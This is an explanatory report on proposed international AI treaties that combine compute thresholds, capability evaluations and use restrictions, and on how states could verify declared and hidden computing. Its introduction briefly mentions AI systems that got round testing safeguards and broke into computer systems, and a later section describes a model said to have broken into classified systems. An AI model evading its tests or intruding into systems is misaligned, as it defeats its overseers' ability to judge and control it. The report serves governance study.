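# Layered AI treaties that combine compute thresholds, capability evaluations and use restrictions

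## What a layered AI treaty is and why states might want one

A layered AI treaty is a proposed international agreement under which states would control advanced AI with three sets of rules at once. The compute layer would require developers to declare any plan to build an AI model using more than an agreed amount of computing power. Under the evaluation layer, testers would assess what the model can do, and their results would determine whether the developer may continue developing it or release it. The use layer would restrict what people may do with AI systems, and each state would enforce those restrictions at home. No such treaty exists as of December 2026. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) calls the Council of Europe's 2024 Framework Convention the first legally binding international treaty on AI, but it is a different kind of treaty that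 deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

A state can already regulate its own AI companies, but Scholefield and colleagues collect several reasons researchers give for wanting an international agreement as well. The supply chain for AI chips crosses many borders, so no state can check compliance alone. The harm would cross borders too. And a government that makes its own developers slow down has to worry that a rival will not, which tempts both to neglect safety. In September 2026, leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the office of Finland's president. They pointed to AI systems that had got round testing safeguards and broken into real computer systems. They asked only that UN members "explore" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models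 cross capability thresholds. Neither the United States nor China signed, and their summit that month ended with only a promise of further dialogue, as Mills (2026) reported in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*.

Verification is how one state gains confidence that another is keeping an agreed rule. It can expose or deter cheating, and it lets a compliant state show that it is complying. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a tension between transparency and security, because a state that reveals even the location or size of its computing facilities may give away other things it wants to hide. How much states will let foreigners see therefore limits what any treaty can contain.

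### What states can count, and what they care about

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, which computers adjust repeatedly during training as the model works through data. The total number of arithmetic operations this takes is the model's training compute. Developers usually count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, while FLOP/s is the number a chip performs each second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip that can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week. Running at full speed, about 53,000 of these chips would take a week, or a thousand would take about a year, to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, the figure at which the European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties.

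That makes training compute attractive to anyone writing an enforceable rule. A developer can estimate it before training starts, from the model's design and the amount of data, and has to do so anyway to budget. At 2024 prices, Heim and Koessler put the computing cost of a 10²⁵ FLOP run at roughly $7 million and of a 10²⁶ FLOP run at $70 million, so a threshold in that range does not affect most small firms and university groups. The owner of the chips can confirm how much computing they did without reading the developer's code. Chips are also physical objects, so they can't be copied like data or software, and one company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board.

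Compute thresholds measure risk only indirectly. According to Heim and Koessler, more training compute tends to lower a model's loss (a measure of its prediction errors), lower loss tends to bring greater capabilities, and greater capabilities tend to bring more risk. These relationships are loose, because an ability can appear suddenly while loss falls smoothly, and the same ability is more dangerous when there are many capable attackers and weak defences. Heim and Koessler favour compute thresholds but still call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

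Algorithmic progress further weakens the link between compute and capability, because better methods reach a given capability with less computation. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the state of the art. McCandlish concluded that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP on its own could miss highly capable models, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). This is one developer's record, and Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so the rest of the industry may not have moved as far, but a treaty has to cover efficient developers too.

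One could measure something further along the chain. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that laboratories pace themselves by limits based partly on loss. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied that loss is an excellent research tool but has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss is measured on the raw model, before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems. It would therefore miss much of what makes a model useful or dangerous.

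A capability evaluation directly tests what a model can do. Testers might set it to break into a practice computer network, ask it for help with the hard steps of making a biological weapon, or see how much AI research it can do unaided. The result is a much more direct measure of danger than a count of operations, but it is also much easier to get wrong. Testers have to work at elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can, because a model that fails a task today may manage it next month with extra training or better tools. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such improvements can have as much effect as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. Small changes in the wording of a question can also shift a model's score, and nobody can list every dangerous ability in advance. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British government's testing institute, which acknowledged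 that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe.

Governments may also disagree about what counts as a dangerous cyberattack capability, or whether a given test shows it, even if they agree on what a compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations means. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) treats consensus on how to define, measure and verify such capabilities as something researchers still have to build.

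A treaty can also restrict how AI is used, which is where the harm happens. A model that finds flaws in software helps both the engineer who wants to repair them and the attacker who wants to exploit them. Use restrictions limit the purpose or manner of deployment, however much compute trained the system. A model trained with little compute can still screen job applicants unfairly, which is why Heim and Koessler argue that most AI rules should not depend on training compute at all.

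Use restrictions are the hardest layer for foreign inspectors to observe. A data centre might be translating novels or planning an attack, and the two look much alike from outside. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) argues that computing power has far more innocent uses than the fissile material covered by nuclear controls, so inspectors learn little from its presence alone. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think states could verify rules on development and deployment in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They are much less hopeful about verifying detailed rules for mobile AI devices in sensitive fields such as weapons, where they expect severe political obstacles.

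So the easier a thing is to verify, the less it tends to matter. The same trade-off arises beyond compute. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), it affects when states should lift restrictions, because the conditions that everyone can check without argument are generally not the ones that best track whether lifting the restrictions is safe.

### A filter, a gate and a duty

The layered design is meant to work within that trade-off. The principle comes from Heim and Koessler, though they wrote about domestic regulation. A crude measure should trigger only light, provisional obligations, and burdensome or final ones should wait for a better measure. Compute therefore serves as a filter that picks out the few models that deserve attention, so the rest need not be tested. Evaluation results then determine what the developer may do next. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024)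 divides the roles in the same way and argues that compute and capability thresholds cannot substitute for each other. American environmental regulators also work this way. They begin an ecological risk assessment by asking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and only then do the thorough study.

Foreign inspectors cannot watch every user, so the treaty would oblige each state to pass and enforce use restrictions itself, through a national authority that answers to an international body. This also suits governments that dislike intrusion. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* warns that states are more likely to break an agreement that leaves them too little sovereignty.

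All of this assumes a compute threshold that triggers scrutiny. Some proposals instead use compute to set a limit that nobody may exceed. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer whose model is trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has to notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft, but may still sell it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), by contrast, proposes a system to prevent any training run beyond a critical amount of compute.

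If a harmless model crosses a threshold that triggers scrutiny, the developer loses some time and money on tests, whereas a prohibition keeps the model from being built, so nobody learns that it was harmless. Heim and Koessler infer that stricter requirements should go with higher thresholds, other things being equal. People who draft prohibitions tend to reason the opposite way. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) points out that nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before its developer trains it, so the threshold has to sit below the level at which anyone expects danger. In that draft, monitoring without a prohibition begins at 10²² FLOP, which 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips could perform in about a week. Scholefield and colleagues found that treaty proposals generally set lower thresholds than existing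 or attempted legislation. A proposed threshold is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether crossing it triggers scrutiny or a prohibition.

### One model's passage through the layers

Suppose two fictional rival states, Arden and Boreal, have joined a layered treaty with a scrutiny threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. A company in Arden wants to rent 8,000 H100 chips for ten weeks to train a model called Heron. At full speed, the chips would perform about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. Training runs fall well short of full speed, so the company assumes the chips will run at 40% and estimates a total of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice the threshold.

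The company declares the run to Arden's national authority before it starts, giving the site, dates and expected compute. The firm that owns the chips checks that the declaration exists before it grants access, which the UN Scientific Advisory Board has described as technically feasible. The authority passes the declaration to the treaty's international body, whose inspectors compare it with the data centre's chip activity and power use. At this stage no one has judged Heron dangerous. The company has only had to declare the run and protect the parameters from theft during training.

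When training ends, Arden's AI safety institute, a government body, tests Heron. Its staff give the model tools, train it further on the tasks that worry them and let it try many times. They find that it adds little to a novice's ability to make a biological weapon but is very good at breaking into computer networks. Boreal's institute reviews the results and repeats some of the tests. Arden's authority then grants permission with conditions. The company may run Heron on its own servers for the public, but it may not release the parameters for download, and only security firms that it has vetted may use Heron to probe networks. The authority could have refused permission if the results had been worse. Under the treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose, a network of such institutes could pause development.

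From here on, Arden acts largely on its own. Its law forbids break-ins with or without AI, and requires the company to know who its customers are and keep records. When one vetted firm uses Heron to attack a hospital's network, the company cuts it off and Arden's police investigate. Arden mentions the case in its yearly report to the international body. Boreal reads the report but cannot see the company's records. It also has no good way of knowing whether Arden's intelligence service has its own copy of Heron and is using it against Boreal's ministries, which may well be the use that originally worried Boreal.

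### Do the weaknesses cancel or add up?

Supporters of this design see several chances to catch a problem. If a developer trains a dangerous model below the threshold, the use restrictions still bind whoever deploys it. If the testers overlook an ability, Arden's police may still catch the person who abuses it. Boreal can also strengthen its defences against Arden's spies, because it knows from the declaration that Heron exists and from the tests roughly what it can do.

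A sceptic will point out that the later layers depend heavily on the earlier ones. Nobody tests a model that stays below the compute threshold. If the tests miss Heron's ability to carry out break-ins, Arden has no reason to restrict access to it, and the police learn of the problem only when victims report it. On this view, an error at the threshold affects every later layer, while the treaty reassures governments that might otherwise have stayed alert.

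Algorithmic progress makes the sceptic's case harder to dismiss, because it could strain all the layers at once. As capable models need less compute to train, more of them fall under a fixed threshold, and each one is another system that no institute has tested and that national police have to deal with. Lowering the threshold helps only if states can still find the computers. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* that, as the compute needed for a violation shrinks, the search for hidden facilities is the first part of enforcement to become intractable. After Anthropic published its figures, backslashN (2026), a contributor to the forum LessWrong, called them really bad news for most proposed agreements that rely on compute verification in *backslashN's Shortform*, and wondered whether dangerous training on unmonitored computers was already close. Another contributor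 replied that Anthropic had referred only to most of its models, so the strongest may have used more compute. Both could be right, because a compute threshold may still catch the most capable models but miss those a few months behind. The protection from the other two layers would then depend on how dangerous the missed models can be.

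## The main proposals and what each assigns to compute, evaluation and use

Since 2023, researchers and campaigners have drafted several AI treaties, some in full legal language and others as a short list of provisions. Nearly all start from a compute threshold. They differ on whether anyone may cross it, who decides, and what a developer must do afterwards. Rules on use take up the least space, and some drafts have almost none.

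### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

The closest match to the layered design is the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Scholefield and colleagues wrote after reviewing the earlier proposals. It began as an article in *Time* magazine. The Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out* summarizes the treaty as a call to pause AI development when AI safety institutes determine that its risks have become unacceptable.

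The treaty contains no FLOP figure. The institutes would set the threshold and decide how to count compute, and they could add other measures. Above the threshold, a developer would face audits of its model, security and governance.

The model audit would determine whether development may continue. At intervals during development, testers from an institute or another public body would examine the model's inner workings as well as its answers. They could also demand a safety case, a structured argument in which the developer identifies hazards and gives evidence that the risks stay below an agreed level. The security audit would cover theft and tampering. The governance audit would cover the company's procedures and safety culture, an idea from the nuclear industry, where international inspectors read a plant's documents and interview staff to learn how seriously the staff take safety. Accredited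 private firms could do the security and governance audits.

If the institutes find a model's risk unacceptable, the member states must ensure that its development pauses. Ideally the rule would cover both companies and governments, and both civilian and military models. Unlike several other drafts, this proposal makes no exception for an international laboratory.

However, the draft states that the institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but the duty to pause arises only if they determine that it does. Testers will often be unsure either way, and the draft has no rule for that case.

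The network of institutes also does not include China. Scholefield and colleagues think the treaty needs both China and the United States, but when they wrote in early 2025, China had no official institute, only five bodies that together did similar work. An institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own country, so each member would have to trust the others' results.

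The treaty contains very little on use. Testers consider malicious use when they judge a model, and cloud companies must identify their customers and report how much compute they consume. But no provision restricts what a firm or an army may do with a model that has passed testing. In the earlier example, where the vetted firm used Heron to attack a hospital, Arden could have relied only on its ordinary criminal law and would have had no treaty duty to tell Boreal.

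### Ceilings, licences and joint laboratories

Other drafts add a ceiling on compute. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil's 2023 draft treaty has two thresholds. Above 10²¹ FLOP, developers would have to show that they follow safeguards, such as outside audits and protection against theft. States would prohibit AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP altogether, including their possession and use. The lower threshold is tiny by today's standards, since one H100 at full speed performs that many operations in about twelve days. Scholefield and colleagues report that Miotti and Wasil, in another paper, would let a multinational consortium build models above 10²⁴ FLOP.

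Tolga Bilge's Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation also relies on a shared laboratory. Only this Joint AI Safety Laboratory could train models above 10²³ FLOP, and nobody could train one above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. According to Scholefield and colleagues, regulation also begins at 10²³ FLOP, which would leave no range in which private companies could train large models under supervision.

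The Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges, by Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues, instead defines its tiers by risk. A joint international laboratory would develop models whose risk is more than "tolerable". States would prohibit those with "unacceptable" risk until adequate safety and control methods exist. A framework convention sets broad aims and leaves the details to later agreements, called protocols, as the UN climate convention does. This one lists nine possible protocols. The design depends heavily on evaluation, because someone has to judge how risky a model will be before deciding who may build it.

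Licensing schemes leave more room for private developers. Koopmanschap and Barten compare two of them, *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, and a plan by Anthony Aguirre. Both require a licence from 10²⁵ FLOP and prohibit training above 10²⁷. Both would also require an authority to approve training runs in advance, and chips that the authority can shut off remotely or otherwise disable. *A Narrow Path* adds a licence for modifications that make an existing model more capable, regardless of how much compute they use. This rule is unusual, and it is useful because a modest amount of further training can turn a model that passed its tests into one that would fail them.

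*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) instead divides the work between national and international levels. Each state would apply its own compute-based rules, such as risk assessments, approval before training and conditions for release. An International AI Agency would monitor the national systems, and a separate agreement would control the spread of advanced chips. Robert Trager and colleagues similarly propose an international body that would certify states, with trade restrictions on those that fail.

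### MIRI's compute and research bans

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is the most detailed draft. It aims to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at all mental tasks, until developers can build it safely. MIRI, an American nonprofit, expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if companies build it with current methods. The draft prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring from 10²² FLOP.

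*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the full legal text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also prohibits post-training above 10²³ FLOP. It counts any further training of a model that predates the treaty as post-training. Without this rule, a company could take a model it had trained with 10²⁶ FLOP before the treaty and keep improving it in instalments just under the ceiling.

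For a planned run below the ceiling, the state sends a new international agency a report with the training code and an estimate of the compute, and gives the agency's staff supervised access to the data. The run may go ahead if the agency does not respond within 30 days, though the agency can extend this deadline. During training, the agency can ask for copies of the model and order a pause if it sees worrying capabilities or behaviour. Evaluation therefore has a small role, but a good result never exempts a model from the ceiling. Only the agency's council can authorise larger runs, by a two-thirds vote, for purposes such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles.

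MIRI's *Summary* (2026) calls a compute limit "a solid start". But MIRI expects better algorithms and hardware to lower the compute needed for a dangerous model, so its draft also restricts research into more capable or efficient training methods, AI chips, and training spread over many ordinary computers. Each state's own agency would explain the rules to researchers and penalise violations. International staff could interview scientists and keep track of where they work.

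Enforcement goes well beyond that in the conditional treaty. A state could sabotage another country's AI project or destroy its chips by military force, even if that country never joined. It could do so after sanctions and other measures, or immediately in an emergency. The two versions also distribute power differently. Scher and colleagues start with a council of the United States and China, whereas the draft on the book's website has a 15-seat council, with five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council.

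The agreement sets no general rules for using AI. People could keep using today's models, and the chip restrictions mainly serve to distinguish running a model from training one.

### The proposals of 2026 and the thin use layer

Some newer proposals start from capability. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describes an international effort to "pace the frontier" in *AI 2040: Plan A*. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define pacing as controlling when AI systems above a specified capability level are developed. Compute could still help governments enforce such a schedule, but a developer that reached the specified level with very little compute would be just as much of a problem.

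Craig Martin and Michael Kelly argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026) that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both countries. Their *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026) argues that governments can constrain both development and deployment in ways that outsiders can verify and independently audit.

The United States and China, the two governments that matter most, have begun with other measures. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). In November, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans must stay involved in major military decisions made with AI. The second agreement is a use rule without a compute threshold or evaluation, and Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in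 charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how it will work.

The table compares the drafts that specify tiers. A dash means that neither Scholefield and colleagues nor Koopmanschap and Barten record a rule of that kind.

| Proposal | Scrutiny threshold | Ban threshold | Who evaluates | Use rules | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Set by safety institutes | None; pause if risk is unacceptable | Safety institutes; private auditors for security and governance | Customer checks by cloud companies | Member states |
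| Miotti and Wasil's compute cap | 10²¹ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | Outside auditors, as one possible safeguard | No use of systems above the ban | Member states; an agency to be negotiated |
| Treaty on AI Safety and Cooperation | 10²³ FLOP; joint laboratory only | 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | – | – | International commission |
| Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges | More than "tolerable" risk; joint laboratory only | "Unacceptable" risk | Evaluators not named; results decide | – | – |
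| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁵ FLOP; licence | 10²⁷ FLOP | Licensing authority | Licence for modifications that raise capability | Licensing authority |
| Aguirre's plan | 10²⁵ FLOP; licence | 10²⁷ FLOP | Licensing authority | – | Licensing authority |
| MIRI agreement | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP; 10²³ for post-training | International agency, below the ban only | Exemptions for purposes such as medicine | International agency and states; force as a last resort |

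Heron took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. At that scale, *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's plan would let the company apply for a licence. Bilge's treaty would allow only the joint laboratory to train it. The MIRI agreement and Miotti and Wasil's cap would each require Arden to stop the company from training it.

### Why the thresholds differ by orders of magnitude

The scrutiny thresholds in the table range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a factor of 10,000, and the bans range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a factor of 1,000. Some of the spread exists because the thresholds serve different purposes. At 10²⁵ FLOP, *A Narrow Path* requires a licence, while *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* would prohibit a training run of that size. But this difference in purpose doesn't explain why the bans are so far apart.

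One explanation for the different ceilings is that the drafters want to stop at different points. Scher and colleagues set theirs slightly below the compute used to train several strong models of 2025. They estimate about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, and 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. They prefer to err low because it is uncertain which models will be dangerous. A ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP would allow much more growth, to 200 times their estimate for gpt-oss-120B.

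These gaps can be expressed as years of algorithmic progress. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over six years developers could do with 10²⁴ FLOP what takes 10²⁷ today. A ceiling of 10²⁷ therefore allows roughly six more years of progress than a ceiling of 10²⁴, unless the treaty also restricts research or states revise the number.

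Some proposals also limit processing speed or the size of unmonitored chip groups, which gives inspectors time to notice a system before it reaches the compute threshold. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, *A Narrow Path* limits speed to 10¹⁹ FLOP/s and Aguirre's plan to 10²⁰ FLOP/s. These limits correspond to about 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents. A system running at full speed would need about three years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP under the first limit and about four months under the second, so Aguirre's plan gives inspectors far less time. The MIRI agreement lets chips stay outside monitored facilities only in groups of up to 16 H100-equivalents, which would need two years to reach its much lower compute ceiling.

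Drafters also disagree about which computation to count. Scholefield and colleagues note a dispute over whether a threshold should cover only initial training or also later training and the computation used to run the model. As a result, a model could exceed a 10²⁵ FLOP threshold under one treaty but not under another with the same threshold.

### Conditional permission or a halt

Scher and colleagues object that a conditional treaty would act too late, because testers may discover a dangerous ability only once the model exists. Governments would then have to control inference (running the model) as well as training, which requires more intrusive inspection. If the model could also automate AI research, it might find better algorithms that offset limits on hardware.

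That argument is also a problem for supporters of a halt, because some dangerous models may already exist. An essay in the online magazine Persuasion (2026) criticises governments for failing to respond as companies race to build AI smarter than people. According to the essay, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from wide release in April 2026 because it could carry out cyberattacks. The essay also quotes the head of the US National Security Agency, who said that Mythos broke into almost all of "our classified systems" within hours. This is good evidence that governments are behind, but a ban on new training would not control copies of Mythos. That would take rules on access and use, and the MIRI agreement has very few.

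The best argument for a conditional treaty is that it requires less political agreement at the start. Scher and colleagues concede that governments are not yet willing to halt, and that a halt would forgo useful technology, end the American lead and risk exposing secrets. Scholefield and colleagues suspect that people may act only after they see concrete harm. Under a conditional treaty, a government that thinks the danger is exaggerated can sign because it expects the institutes never to find grounds for a pause, and a worried government can sign because they might. But the disagreement then returns at a worse time, when a company has spent a fortune on a model and its own government has to stop it.

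Much depends on whether officials must prove that a model is dangerous or developers must prove that it is safe. Luca Righetti, whom Scholefield and colleagues discuss, assumes that officials will need to show danger, and wants tests that would persuade a sceptical public, such as a controlled trial of whether novices could make a biological weapon with a model's help. Miotti and Wasil would make the developer prove safety, as other high-risk industries do, though they admit that nobody can yet supply the ideal proof, which would include an understanding of how the model reaches its conclusions. Demanding that proof today would turn a treaty's conditional permission into a halt, while requiring officials to prove danger would let almost everything go ahead until a test produced an alarming result.

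Scher and colleagues would consider lifting the halt after researchers had built up a years-long record of solving problems in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They also want strong controls on misuse, a development project under global monitoring, and agreement that the alignment methods work for superintelligence. These conditions apply to the whole field, whereas the conditional treaty lets one model pass while another fails. The choice between the halt and the conditional treaty depends largely on whether we can learn enough about the danger by testing individual models. There is little reason to think we can yet for loss of human control over AI, the risk that most concerns MIRI.

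American law complicates both designs. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that a system for classifying AI research would be a "classic prior restraint", a government order that blocks speech in advance and is rarely allowed by US courts. They consider limits on the release of open models to fall in a related category. MIRI's plan looks more exposed because the research ban is essential to it, but a safety institute that refused to let a company publish its model's parameters could face a similar challenge.

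Some critics reject AI arms control altogether. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, start from AI's potential to increase a state's power, which is why the United States and China are investing so heavily in it. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, thinks a deal is possible but that China will refuse one that leaves it permanently in second place. Salib's point may count against conditional permission more than against a halt, because approving models one at a time could preserve the American lead, whereas MIRI's ceiling would hold both countries to the same limit on new training. Washington has so far shown no wish to accept such a limit.

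## How declared and hidden computing is checked

A compute threshold is of little use unless states can find out how much computing the others have done. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide the problem into questions that need different evidence: whether the developer did the work it declared, whether that work accounts for everything the known data centres could have done, and whether the state has undeclared data centres. They also ask whether the declared models meet the treaty's rules, which depends largely on capability evaluations.

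In the earlier example, Arden's company declared that it would train Heron on 8,000 H100 chips for ten weeks. Boreal would want evidence that the company spent those weeks training Heron, that the chips ran no other large job, and that Arden has no second cluster elsewhere. Boreal could not rule out a second cluster by inspecting the declared data centre, however thoroughly, and satellite photographs of every data centre in Arden would not show what any of them computes.

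Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of AI chips for months, because checking smaller ones would require finer measurements and more intrusion into ordinary computing. Even for large projects, the declarations would contain a company's most valuable secrets, including the model's parameters, training data and code. Much of the engineering is therefore meant to let a foreign inspector check this material without seeing or copying it.

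### Tracking chips and counting them

The location of chips is the easiest thing to check. Under a chip registry, each AI chip would get an identity at the factory, and its owners would report every sale and move until the chip was destroyed. Inspectors would visit a random sample of chips and compare them with the registry. They would learn who has the chips and where, but not what the chips compute.

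A registry is practical because so few companies make the parts. TSMC makes most advanced AI chips, only three firms produce the fast memory these chips need, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that no state could build a secret factory for frontier chips today, and that treaty members could halt production at any factory they could not track. No international registry exists yet. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated the readiness of 20 techniques and judged that a registry needs engineering work but no fundamental research.

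Chips could also report their own positions. A server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, and replies to several servers narrow the area. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. But Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), warn that current chips are probably not secure enough to keep a determined owner from faking the result. The method is therefore likely to work better against smugglers than against a government.

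Inspectors can also visit a data centre, count the chips, look for tampering and install cameras. MIRI compares this to inspections under the START nuclear treaty and thinks states could begin almost immediately. Ansari also rates inspections as ready now, though they take a lot of labour and show only what is there on the day of the visit.

A chip count gives an upper limit on the training compute a state could have used, which for Heron's cluster was about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. If a state has few enough chips, the count alone proves that it stayed under a threshold. The count proves much less about a state with large data centres, because most chips that run AI models for customers can also train new ones. Inspectors have to measure the chips while they are running to tell the two uses apart.

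### Measuring a data centre at work

Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors use the declarations to estimate how many operations the work required and how long the chips should have taken. Inspectors would then compare these estimates with sensor readings, such as the chips' power draw. If the declared work seems unnecessarily slow, or the chips used more power than it needed, the declaration is probably incomplete.

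Such estimates have a margin of error, and its importance depends on the threshold. If inspectors could estimate how busy Heron's chips were only to within five percentage points of full speed, about 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations could go unexplained over ten weeks. That is well below a scrutiny threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, but more than twice the ceiling in the MIRI agreement.

Several experiments in 2026 tested what inspectors could learn from electricity alone. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of task. Their software distinguished training, running a model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it. Training is recognisable mainly because each step ends by updating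 the model's parameters, which never happens when a model is only answering requests.

That software had to learn from examples of training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded only the permitted work and flagged anything that looked different from it. On one H200 GPU, the monitor caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. The result depends on the permitted work being recorded honestly. If inspectors leave out a permitted task, the monitor raises constant alarms and they notice the mistake. But if the recording includes training, the monitor may miss later training with no sign of a fault.

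If each of the 8,000 chips in Heron's cluster had a sensor with the same error rate, one false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive about 900 false alarms an hour. They would probably have to look for alarms on many chips at once, since a large training run uses thousands together. Kimpson's experiment used one chip and a small model, so it could not test how well this works.

A single meter for the whole building would be much cheaper. During large-scale training, chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results, so the building's power use rises and falls about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes software that tracks this rhythm as it speeds up and slows down. In simulated data, the software detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%, if the operator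 did nothing to disguise the training. With 288 five-minute periods in a day, a data centre doing no training would set off about three alarms daily unless inspectors combined readings over a longer time. Other machinery with a similar rhythm can also trigger the alarm.

Ansari rates power monitoring as ready to detect a large computing facility, but not to identify AI work reliably. The new experiments are encouraging, but none took place in a working data centre with thousands of chips.

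### Recording what the chips do

Inspectors can get more detail from the data that passes through a data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes a device that would sit on every cable between the data centre and the outside world. For each piece of traffic, it would compute a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. It would send only the hash to the inspectors, and the operator would keep the data. The inspectors would then choose hashes at random, and the operator would have to deliver the matching data to a secure facility for checking. The operator could also watch everything the device sent to make sure no secrets leaked.

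If a fraction p of the records is false, k random checks expose at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With 3,200 checks, inspectors would have a 96% chance of catching an operator who misreports one record in a thousand, however much traffic there is. If only one record in a million were false, the chance would fall to about 0.3%. The method therefore suits a treaty meant to catch large-scale cheating better than one meant to catch a single forbidden message.

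A tap on the outside cables is meant to keep anyone from getting the results of secret work out of the building, but it cannot stop the work itself. Taps on the connections between chips would reveal much more, but according to Baker and colleagues the most powerful version requires manufacturers to redesign the hardware next to the chips. The device for the outside cables does not exist yet either, though its designers think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration model in a few months.

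The chips could also keep the record. Secure boot allows a chip to start only with approved system software, which could then log the chip's work and sign the log. Confidential computing lets a chip work on data that the chip's owner cannot read. Together they could give inspectors a signed certificate that a particular model came from particular code and data. No other technique gives as complete a view of what a chip did.

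Nvidia, Huawei and Google have all introduced or announced chips with confidential computing, but they did not design it to withstand a government that owns the chips. Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break the current versions. Researchers with small budgets have defeated security features from leading companies, and Intel counted 55 weaknesses in its own and AMD's confidential computing technologies that became known in 2024. Ansari adds that Nvidia's confidential computing does not yet cover jobs that run across many chips, which include all frontier training. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw once a chip is made, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

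### Running part of the work again

Even with a complete record of the traffic, inspectors need to know whether the declared model produced the declared results. They can rerun a randomly chosen piece of the work on computers they trust and compare the results. To do this they need the model, the code and the original input, which the operator will not want to hand over.

Harack and colleagues propose that rival states jointly build and guard a neutral data centre. Its computers would check the operator's data and release only the verdict. Nobody has built such a data centre, and Harack and colleagues say a realistic plan for one still needs research.

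Rounding also makes it harder to check a computation by rerunning it. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the total depends slightly on the order of the additions, and AI chips change that order according to how busy they are. Two runs of the same computation can therefore give slightly different answers. If inspectors accept answers that are close but not identical, a dishonest operator has some room to change the software or do extra work unnoticed.

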